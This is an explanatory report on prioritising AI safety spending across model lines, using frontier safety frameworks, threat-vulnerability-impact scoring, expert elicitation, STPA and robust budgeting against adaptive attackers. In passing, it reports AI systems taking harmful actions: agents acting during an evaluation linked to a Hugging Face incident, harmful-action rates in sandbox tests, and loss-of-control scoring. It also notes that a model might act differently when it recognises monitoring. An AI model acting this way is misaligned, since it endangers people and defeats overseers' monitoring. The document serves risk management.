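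Checking a smaller model against an earlier one, instead of assessing it in full, can save a lot of specialist time. Suppose a full assessment takes 40 specialist days and a check against an earlier model takes 4. A company with a flagship and two smaller models would need 120 days to assess all three in full, but only 48 if the smaller two qualified for the check. The specialists could spend the other 72 days on the flagship or on a weakness that affects all three.

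If the original assessment missed a dangerous ability, every assessment that reuses it may repeat the mistake. A cheaper model can also behave worse than a more capable one, as Sonnet 5.5 did in Anthropic's sandbox scenarios. A quick capability test would not detect this, so checks on a smaller model should cover its behaviour and safeguards.

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how firm such rules are across the industry. It scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

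The study also calculated the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
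| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The best score in risk analysis was lower than the best score in any other area. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that has not defined an acceptable level of risk cannot tell when a model has enough safeguards. It can use tiers to decide which model gets specialists first, but not when those specialists should move on to the next model.

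Governance has the largest of the four gaps between the median and best practice, at 55 percentage points. Only four of the twelve companies scored above zero for having an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide later whether to pause.

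These percentages measure how closely the documents match one ideal of risk management, not how safe the companies' models are. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement and that companies may act differently from what they publish. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the work they based the criteria on. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026, after it was scored, so its scores may not fit the current version.

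### Strengths and gaps of tiers

The main advantage of tiers is that they require little information. A company can place a model in a tier without knowing how many people will try to misuse it or how much harm each success would cause. A clear result is also hard to bargain over. A product manager might dispute an estimate of expected loss, but would find it much harder to dispute a working attack on a browser.

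Results are often less clear than that. *Path to Astra* describes findings from August and September 2026, but critics had already questioned the thresholds when OpenAI revised them in 2025. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold in cybersecurity vague. It also objects that a model must be able to automate attacks to meet the threshold, since AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it can do that. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below one of its thresholds for AI research, but conceded that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the evidence is ambiguous, people can end up bargaining over the threshold instead of the budget.

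A company can reduce this problem by treating a model as above the threshold until there is good evidence that it is not. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, and Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.6 by publishing a sabotage risk report anyway. This approach is safer, but it puts more models in the upper tier, so being in that tier gives each model less priority for safety resources.

Tiers do not rank the models within them. If two models are both High in cybersecurity and one has much weaker safeguards, the company cannot use the shared label to decide which needs its next engineer. Technical progress makes the problem worse because more models pass a fixed threshold and end up in the same tier. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by September it had one at Critical.

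The number of users has little effect on a model's tier, either. In the invented case from the first section, 200 requests a month for malicious software led to an expected loss of $100,000 a month. If a model with the same abilities and safeguards received 20,000 such requests a month, the expected loss would rise to $10 million, but its tier would not change. Both losses are far below the harm that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent, so other policies would have to deal with them. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is a partial exception, since it depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what that system can access. To compare lines with different numbers of users, a company has to include threat in its calculation, as numerical scoring does.

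Rules tied to release can also miss models that a company is still testing, as in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to the evaluation in which the agents were running.

OpenAI has since moved many of its checks to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external use. OpenAI also now prefers to train frontier models without live internet access. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Because of these earlier reviews, a model can require staff and testing time before it has any customers.

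### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

The safeguards a company requires for each tier can also depend on what other companies do. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area of capability. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the policy changes had divided safety and security experts.

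The argument for this provision is that blocking misuse removes less risk when the blocked users can switch to a competitor's model. In the invented case, two requests a month succeed and each causes $50,000 of damage. Suppose a safeguard would block both, but 80% of the blocked users would then do the same damage with the competitor's model. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss from the company's model by $100,000 a month, but the total expected loss by only $20,000. A company that wants to reduce total harm might do better to spend the money on a danger for which no competitor offers a substitute.

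This reasoning applies much less to harm that a model causes by itself. If OpenAI's agents attack a network during an evaluation, a less safe model elsewhere does not reduce the damage. A company that lowers its requirements for a whole area of capability should therefore treat safeguards against misuse separately from containment and monitoring. OpenAI's provision does not require the company to spend any savings on other safety work, so the money could go to capability research.

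One company's adjustment could also give the next company a reason to adjust. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor slows such a decline, but it does not set a fixed minimum. When OpenAI announced that Astra was ready for release, it argued that Astra's own safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, rather than relying on the provision.

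Anthropic has made its commitments depend on competitors in a different way. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company dropped its promise to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It also turned some demanding measures, including a high security standard from the research organisation RAND, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards.

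Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay such a model if all competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. If only one competitor has a better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily to delay. Competitors' progress on safeguards can therefore increase the resources Anthropic has to put into its most capable line of models.

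If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve ordinary reports on their own.

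## Scoring each model line by threat, vulnerability and impact

A risk score can rank the models within a capability tier, which the tier itself does not do. The score multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact to give one number for each model line. These factors are hard to estimate, and ordinary errors can change which line ranks first.

### The formula and its origin

The formula from the first section, risk = threat × vulnerability × impact, comes from US counterterrorism planning. In the 2004 financial year, the Department of Homeland Security gave $675 million to 50 urban areas that it considered most at risk of an attack. Critics objected that the money did not follow the risk, but they had no agreed definition of risk. Some people meant the known plans of terrorists, others meant exposed targets such as power stations, and others meant the number of people who might die. Willis,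 Morral and colleagues at RAND (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, combined the three ideas by defining risk as

P(attack) × P(damage | attack) × E(damage | successful attack),

where P is a probability, E is an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The product is the damage to expect in an average year. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers used the same three factors in RAMCAP (Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection), a method it developed with the department's support so that the owners of, say, a chemical plant and a dam could compare their risks.

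FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a similar formula used in cybersecurity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk the way insurers do. FAIR uses the frequency of threats, whereas Willis and colleagues use a probability. Frequency suits an AI company better, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a popular model may face hundreds of attempts a year.

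Averaging over very different attackers can make the score badly wrong. Suppose 90 amateurs and 10 experts each try to misuse a model once. The amateurs succeed 1% of the time and cause 10 units of harm per success, while the experts succeed 20% of the time and cause 1,000. The expected harm is 9 units from the amateurs and 2,000 from the experts, or 2,009 in total. A company that first averaged vulnerability and impact over all 100 attempts would get 0.029 and 109. Multiplying these by the 100 attempts gives a score of about 316. The company should therefore score each kind of attempt separately and add the results.

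### Estimating the factors for an AI model

The formula covers both misuse by people and harmful action by the model itself, but the company needs different evidence for each.

| Factor | Misuse by people | Harmful action by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Harmful attempts a year, from logs and intelligence about attackers | Tasks a year × the share in which the model begins a harmful action |
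| Vulnerability | Probability that an attempt gets past the safeguards and the attack then succeeds | Probability that monitoring, permissions and containment all fail to stop the action |
| Impact | Damage beyond what the attacker could have done without the model | Damage the model can do with the access it has |

In counterterrorism, threat is probably the most uncertain factor, because agencies know so little about terrorists' goals and abilities. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can assess threat better because it can examine the requests, though it will still miss attackers who disguise their purpose. For an open-weight model, the developer has to rely on outside reports. Jackson and colleagues warn that incident databases often lack detail about which AI tools an attacker used, and that it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

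The number of users may be a poor substitute for scoring threat, vulnerability and impact. Willis and colleagues tested the equivalent measure for cities and found that population was little better than random guessing as an indicator of a city's share of terrorism risk. Population weighted by density came much closer to the estimates of a detailed insurance model. However, even a good simple indicator would not show how a new safeguard changed the risk.

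A company can study vulnerability more directly by having specialists attack the safeguards and testing what the model can do. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, mainly show whether a model has an ability. According to Jackson and colleagues, they are a poor measure of how likely people are to use that ability in practice.

For the model's own conduct, the rate of harmful actions should come from ordinary use. A model that carried out 100,000 tasks a year and began a harmful action in one in every 10,000 would make ten attempts a year. Anthropic's 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 would be the wrong rate because it comes from the sandbox tests. To estimate vulnerability, the company could stage harmful actions and count how many its monitoring misses.

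*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies several factor scores to measure how close a model is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. The paper reports an overall correlation of 0.57 in contained simulations of long tasks, where 1 would be a perfect match. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to loss of control than GPT-5.2, despite similar capabilities. Such a score could help a company rank its models, but the company could not add it to a misuse score because it measures closeness to danger rather than expected harm per year.

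Scoring impact requires a common unit, and choosing one involves a value judgement. Willis and colleagues compare a business district with an industrial area where an attack would cause similar economic losses but fewer deaths. The business district is at greater risk if deaths matter most, but the two are nearly equal if economic losses matter most. An AI company faces the same choice if one model line is mostly a cybersecurity risk and another could help someone make a biological weapon. It should check whether its ranking changes when it gives deaths more or less weight.

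### Four invented model lines

Suppose a company has four model lines and measures all harm in one unit.

| Model line | Threat (attempts a year) | Vulnerability | Impact (harm units) | Risk score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flagship | 20 | 0.02 | 500 | 200 | 38% |
| B: mass-market | 400 | 0.01 | 20 | 80 | 15% |
| C: open-weight | 100 | 0.30 | 5 | 150 | 28% |
| D: internal research | 10 | 0.05 | 200 | 100 | 19% |
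| Total | | | | 530 | 100% |

Line B faces 20 times as many attempts as Line A but has the lowest score, because few attempts succeed and each success does limited damage. Line C comes second because 30 attempts a year succeed, even though those successes are the least harmful.

Line A averages only 0.4 successful attempts a year, so it would have none in about two years out of three. A manager who looked only at last year's damage would probably see a steady loss from Line C and nothing from Line A, although Line A has the higher expected harm. The scores show where the risk is, but not where the next unit of safety resources would reduce it most.

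### From benchmark results to probabilities

The research organisation SaferAI has developed one of the leading methods for estimating such numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out its six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

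The first step is to choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The cybersecurity example has 560 possible combinations, so the researchers keep a small set of realistic ones in which AI could make a difference. In one scenario, moderately skilled criminals attack a small company with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

Next, the researchers split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes gives the threat. The probability of success needs the most detail, so they divide an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. If the attacker has to complete every step, the probability of success is

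*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the probability of completing a step once the earlier ones have succeeded. If two independent routes lead past the same obstacle, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

Line A's vulnerability of 0.02 could come from four steps with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The last step is the bottleneck, because a better model that made the first step certain to succeed would raise vulnerability only to 0.025, while one that made the last step certain would raise it to 0.2. Halving any of the four probabilities would halve the risk, so the defender's best target is the one that takes the fewest resources to halve.

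The researchers then use past incidents and expert review to estimate how much harm the attackers would do without AI. To check that reviewers were paying attention, they gave one expert twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three.

To estimate how much AI helps an attacker, researchers pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For the cybersecurity scenarios, they used Cybench, which has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each task, experts estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with a model that can solve that task but none harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

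The experts' answers link benchmark results to probabilities. Suppose they think that a model that can solve a harder task would raise the bottleneck probability in Line A from 0.1 to 0.2. If the company's next flagship solves that task, its vulnerability doubles to 0.04 and its score doubles to 400, assuming nothing else changes.

Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the expected damage, and repeats this many times using different experts' ranges. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of risk estimates instead of a single score.

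A developer would have to account for its own safeguards. The cybersecurity study assumes that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous abilities, which is nearly true of an open model but not of one behind good classifiers. The developer could add a step for getting past the safeguards, with a probability of success near 1 for Line C and lower for Line A. Without that step, two lines with the same abilities would get the same vulnerability score, even if one were much better protected.

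Murray and colleagues propose using the results to direct defensive work at bottlenecks, decide which risks to study further, and set limits on acceptable risk. A company could also compare its predictions with later events. If it predicted that a model would increase damage tenfold and actual damage hardly changed, it would have good reason to revise its estimates.

The estimates are not yet precise enough to rank model lines with similar scores. In the ransomware scenario, nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, because human experts are scarce and one scenario can take them weeks or months. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the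 total risk added by AI could be more than ten times as high as the model's. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Benchmarks can also become too easy. Once a model solves every task, as Astra did on OpenAI's test of known vulnerabilities, the experts' answers no longer distinguish it from a more capable model.

Unequal effort in listing scenarios can also bias the comparison. Every scenario the company leaves out lowers a line's total, so a flagship with ten scenarios may appear riskier than a cheap model with two simply because staff studied it more. The company can reduce this bias by scoring the same list of scenarios for every line, even if many of the scores are zero.

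### Setting priorities without probabilities

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) avoids these estimates. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces it to an accident model that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s and then developed into STPA with John Thomas. STPA treats accidents as failures to control a whole system of people, software and machines, not just as failures of single parts.

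*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages of analysis. The analyst lists the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, maps who or what controls each process, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out what could cause those actions.

For example, staff might fail to give an instruction to pause a model after an alarm, give it when a pause would itself cause harm, give it too late, or end the pause too soon. The analyst then looks for causes, such as an alarm that reaches nobody at night or an engineer who lacks authority to stop the work. This analysis would suit OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breaches.

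The company sets priorities by starting with the losses it considers worst. In a pilot at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and if Google had done the analysis at the start, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The small amount of staff time is encouraging, but this was one pilot, and reliability is an easier problem than catastrophic misuse.

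If the company in the example started with the worst loss per success, it would examine the lines in the order A, D, B, C. Line C has the second-highest risk score but would come last because each success does only 5 units of harm. STPA therefore cannot replace a risk score when harms differ greatly in frequency. It is better at finding problems that a score might omit, such as one flawed approval process that affects several lines. A company could use STPA to find scenarios and then estimate their risk, if it has enough evidence.

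### What goes wrong with ratings from 1 to 5

Many organisations rate each factor from 1 to 5 instead of estimating it, and some multiply the ratings. This can rank a small risk above a much larger one. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 multiply to 27, while 5, 5 and 1 multiply to 25, so the first risk looks slightly larger. But if each extra point stands for a tenfold increase, the second risk is 100 times as large, because its ratings add up to two points more.

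The same problem affects the four model lines. In the table below, each level covers a factor of ten. For example, a threat of 10 to 99 attempts scores 3, and one of 100 to 999 scores 4.

| Model line | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Product of ratings | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 200 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 | 80 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 | 150 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 100 |

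Lines A, B and D tie, even though A's risk is 2.5 times B's. Line C drops from second place to last. If C had 99 attempts instead of 100, its threat rating would fall from 4 to 3 and its product from 40 to 30, so a 1% drop in risk would cut the product by a quarter.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices, which are grids that combine ratings for likelihood and severity. The problems include giving very different risks the same rating, reversing the order of risks and neglecting uncertainty. Krisper recommends replacing the matrices with fully quantitative methods. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in a 2008 paper that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance if frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The four model lines fit that pattern because B and C face the most attempts but have the lowest impact.

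Defenders of ratings reply that they help teams discuss risks they cannot quantify. This is reasonable when the alternative is a precise number that nobody can justify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards also accept qualitative and semi-quantitative measures, depending on the context and purpose. Rating a model can reveal, for example, that the security team considers it hard to misuse and the product team does not. But that benefit comes from the discussion, which teams can have without multiplying the ratings.

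If a company wants to combine ratings, it should define each level by a range of numbers. When each level covers a factor of ten, it should add the ratings. All four model lines then score 11. A tie is the right result for such coarse levels, because the four risk scores are within a factor of 2.5 of each other.

### Reporting ranges

Uncertainty about a single factor can change the order of the four lines. Suppose the company knows Line D's vulnerability only to within a factor of ten, from 0.016 to 0.16. The line's score could then be anywhere from 32, which would rank it last, to 320, which would rank it first.

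In practice, the company would be unsure about several lines at once. The next table gives each line one uncertain factor. Line B's range is narrow because the company has good logs of its use. The last column shows how often each line has the highest score in a simulation with independent errors and values drawn uniformly from each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Model line | Uncertain factor | Range of the factor | Range of the score | Probability of ranking first |
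|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Impact | 160 to 1,600 harm units | 64 to 640 | 52% |
| B | Threat | 300 to 500 attempts | 60 to 100 | 1% |
| C | Threat | 32 to 320 attempts | 48 to 480 | 32% |
| D | Vulnerability | 0.016 to 0.16 | 32 to 320 | 14% |

Line A is still the most likely to rank first, but it loses that place in almost half of the simulations. A manager who saw only the scores of 200 and 150 would probably be too confident that A is riskier than C. The company should therefore report the range and the chance of ranking first alongside each score.

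Rankings are more robust when the estimates are further apart. Willis and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which each city's true risk could differ from its estimate by up to a factor of ten in either direction. New York's share of the total varied widely, from 2.8% to 96.1%, but it ranked above Baton Rouge in every simulation because even its lowest share was about ten times Baton Rouge's highest, 0.27%.

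Errors that affect every line equally do not change the order either. If the company underestimated the impact of all attacks by half, the total would double to 1,060 and Line A would still come first. This is partly why Jackson and colleagues think risk models can help set priorities even when they give different totals for damage. If several risk models built on different assumptions put the same line first, the company can be more confident in that result.

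Best guesses can also understate risk, because a small chance of harm ten times worse than expected raises the average more than an equal chance of a better outcome lowers it. Under the assumptions in the table, Line A's average score is about 250, not 200. The company should use the average when it calculates expected harm.

The ranges also show which estimates deserve more testing. Counting the attempts on Line B more accurately would almost never change which line ranks first. Staging harmful actions to measure how often Line D's monitoring misses them could be much more informative. If the tests showed that Line D's vulnerability was at most 0.06, its score could not exceed 120 and it would seldom rank first.

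## Turning scores into a budget

To allocate by marginal return instead of risk score, a company needs a list of possible projects with the cost and expected effect of each.

### One budget, two ways to spend it

The four invented model lines have risk scores of 200 (A, the flagship), 80 (B, mass-market), 150 (C, open-weight) and 100 (D, internal research), which add up to 530. Suppose the company has 10 units of safety resources and five projects to choose from.

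| Project | Cost | Effect | Risk removed if funded alone | Risk removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 5 | Cuts A by 10% | 20 | 4 |
| B only | 2 | Cuts B by 50% | 40 | 20 |
| C only | 5 | Cuts C by 10% | 15 | 3 |
| D only | 3 | Cuts D by 60% | 60 | 20 |
| Shared monitoring | 5 | Cuts A by 30%, B by 10% and D by 20% | 60 + 8 + 20 = 88 | 17.6 |

A manager who started with the highest scores would fund the projects for A and C. Together they cost 10 and remove 20 + 15 = 35.

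The same 10 units would pay for the B project, the D project and shared monitoring. Monitoring lowers A from 200 to 140. Two projects act on B and two on D, so the cuts compound:

B: 80 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36

D: 100 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 32

Line C stays at 150. The new total is 140 + 36 + 150 + 32 = 358, so this package removes 172, almost five times as much as the other.

The table's figures for the three projects add up to 188, but together the projects would remove only 172, because monitoring has less risk left to cut on B and D once the other two are in place. The exact total depends on how much the projects overlap. If monitoring caught only attempts on B and D that the dedicated projects would have stopped anyway, the package would remove 160, which is still more than any other affordable combination.

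*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) compared such rules in simulations. Simple formulas that considered only the size of a risk sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Ranking projects by risk removed per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets, which paid for very few projects. Cox deliberately chose conditions that favoured the simple formulas, with independent factors and projects that did not affect each other.

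The example also shows the exception for small budgets. With only 7 units, a company that worked down the list by return would fund B and D, remove 100, and have 2 units left, too few to fund another project. Funding B and monitoring would use all 7 units and remove 124. Five projects allow only 32 combinations, so the company can check them all, and software can do the same for longer lists.

Comparing whole packages may also help managers avoid the common error of spreading money too evenly. In an experiment by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, people made this error when dividing a fixed budget among several independent catastrophes, any one of which would be fatal. The chances of surviving each catastrophe multiply, so if they are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80% (9% × 40% is 3.6%, while 4% × 80% is 3.2%). Elga, Zhu and Griffiths suggest showing decision makers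 complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of separate options. The multiplication matters much less when every risk is small, and Elga agrees that the effect is modest when each chance of survival is above 90%.

### What the scores leave out

The project list improves on the scores but still relies on them, and Cox, the most persistent critic of the formula behind them, thinks the formula is the wrong place to start. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), he argues that the formula leaves out correlations among its factors, that the resulting risks do not add up properly, and that the scores cannot show how best to divide defensive resources. He also considers the three numbers subjective and ambiguous.

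Averaging over good and bad years distorts a score when its factors are correlated, just as averaging over amateurs and experts does. Suppose Line B's 400 attempts a year and vulnerability of 0.01 are averages of two equally likely years. In a quiet year, people make 100 attempts and 0.2% succeed. In a bad year, somebody publishes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards), which raises the success rate to 1.8%. Attempts also rise, to 700, because attackers prefer methods that work. The quiet year has 0.2 successes and the bad year 12.6, an average of 6.4. At 20 units of harm per success, the expected harm is 128 units a year, not the 80 you get by multiplying the averages.

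Projects can also depend on one another in ways that a ranking of separate projects doesn't show. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that priority lists fail to get the most from a budget when the benefits of different projects are uncertain but correlated. Suppose a company can afford two of three projects that cost the same. Two of the three rely on the same untested classifier, which has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each removes 50 units of risk. The third uses a different method, which has a 50% chance of removing 44 units. A ranking by average benefit would choose the two classifier projects, which together remove 50 units on average but have a 50% chance of removing nothing. Replacing one of them with the third project lowers the average to 47 and the chance of removing nothing to 25%. A company that mainly wanted to avoid having no protection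 would choose the mixed pair.

This objection applies to rankings by return as well as by risk, but a company that compares whole packages can deal with it. Attackers are a harder problem because they may change their plans once they see what the company has done.

### Attackers who move to another line

The B project halves Line B's vulnerability to 0.005. Suppose 100 of the 400 attempts on B then move to C, where they succeed as often and do as much harm as other attempts on C.

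B: 300 × 0.005 × 20 = 30

C: 200 × 0.30 × 5 = 300

B's risk falls by 50 and C's rises by 150, so the project that tied for the highest return raises the company's total risk by 100. Each attempt that moves from B to C adds 1.4 to the total, so only 29 such attempts, about 7% of those on B, would cancel the 40-unit reduction the project was meant to achieve.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the basic difference between terrorism and an earthquake is that an attacker can respond to the defender's analysis. An attacker who knows how the defender ranked five possible attacks might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting failure, and choose the middle one. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker had reacted to it. Another attacker might trust the ranking and choose the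 attack rated most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example, an attacker can strike one of two targets, with a 60% chance of success against the easier target and 30% against the harder one. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can either protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at whichever target is hit.

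A standard analysis predicts an attack on the easier target and puts all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether that attack would work. If it would, the attacker goes ahead, and if not, switches to the harder target. The expected number of lives saved is then:

Easier target only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Both targets: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

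Splitting the protection is better because it also covers the attacker's second choice. If the attacker could learn nothing useful in advance, they would always attack the easier target, and splitting would save only 480,000 lives. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which the formula does not include.

Success rates from past attacks can also mislead. Brown and Cox invent records in which 46% of attacks by method A succeeded but only 11% of attacks by method B did, so a defender would naturally guard against A. However, skilled attackers had made most of the attempts with A and very few with B. They succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. A defence that pushed attackers from A to B would therefore roughly double both groups' success rates.

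An AI company could easily make the same mistake if experts mainly attacked its flagship model and amateurs mainly attacked its cheap models. It could score the two groups separately only if it could tell them apart.

### Choosing after predicting the response

Cox's alternative in his 2008 paper is a two-level model. For each allocation *d* that the defender could choose, the model works out the attacker's best response, *a*\*(*d*). The defender then picks the allocation with the lowest expected loss *L* given that response:

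minimise *L*(*d*, *a*\*(*d*)) over all affordable *d*.

The order matters, because the defender no longer assigns a fixed probability to each attack before deciding how to defend.

To predict how attackers would respond, the company has to know what they want, which is difficult even in the invented example. An average attempt on B does 0.2 units of harm, and one on C does 1.5. Attackers who wanted only to cause as much harm as possible would already be using C, so those using B must care about something else, perhaps the trouble of running an open-weight model on their own machines. The company would have to estimate how much that trouble deters them before it could predict how many would move to C.

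When the defender cannot predict the response, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists the responses that seem possible and chooses the allocation whose worst result is the least bad. Suppose the company thinks anywhere from 0 to 100 attempts could move from B to C if it funds the B project, and that its other projects would not move any attempts.

| Package | Cost | Risk removed if no attempts move | Risk removed if 100 attempts move |
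|---|---|---|---|
| B, D and shared monitoring | 10 | 172 | 31 |
| D and shared monitoring | 8 | 136 | 136 |
| A and C | 10 | 35 | 35 |

The package that removed 172 could remove as little as 31, less than the package chosen by looking only at the highest scores. Funding just D and monitoring removes 136 in either case and leaves 2 units unspent. This robust choice gives up 36 units of risk reduction in the best case to avoid losing 105 in the worst. The rule is cautious, and its result depends heavily on the list of possible responses. If the company had good evidence that at most 20 attempts would move, it should fund the B project.

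The example assumes that attackers respond only to the B project, partly because D is an internal line. A model that begins a harmful action inside the company does not switch to another product when monitoring stops it. The model might still behave differently if it recognised the monitoring, so the company cannot assume its own models never adapt.

Even with better calculations of return, an AI company would still need to think about attackers. Cox (2009), in *Improving Risk-Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications*, warns that even a system that ranks packages by how much risk they remove can increase risk by giving intelligent attackers valuable information. But Brown and Cox point out that credible information about defences can also deter people. The company might therefore publicise how quickly it catches misuse without disclosing which model line it protects least.

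### The defence of probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of attack probabilities in response to a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee had reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism and wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries. Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt, and they propose estimating the probability of each attack given the present defences and re-estimating it whenever the defences change. For instance, protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles should lower the estimated probability that terrorists will try to use such missiles.

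Ezell and colleagues also doubt that anyone can reliably predict how attackers will respond, because a defender can rarely tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, let alone changed their plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing decision makers the original estimate alongside the adjusted one. A model that assumes the adversary always makes the best possible choice also has limitations, and they conclude that no single method is enough.

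They also argue that avoiding numbers does not avoid the uncertainty. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department understood something much lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that however often analysts revise an estimate, they cannot base it on knowledge that only the attackers have. They add that nobody has shown that the three-factor formula produces better results than chance.

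How far this dispute applies to an AI company depends on the type of harm. Ordinary misuse of a model that runs on the company's own servers is common enough for the company to count attempts before and after a change. It can therefore use measurements to re-estimate, as Ezell and colleagues propose, which is seldom possible in counterterrorism. Catastrophic misuse is too rare for that, and the attackers may well know things the company does not, so the robust approach seems better for this type of harm.

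Even with good logs, the company may see only part of how people respond to its spending. If it funded the B project and attempts on B fell from 400 to 300, it would know that there were 100 fewer attempts, but not whether the people behind them had given up or downloaded C.

### How large the budget should be

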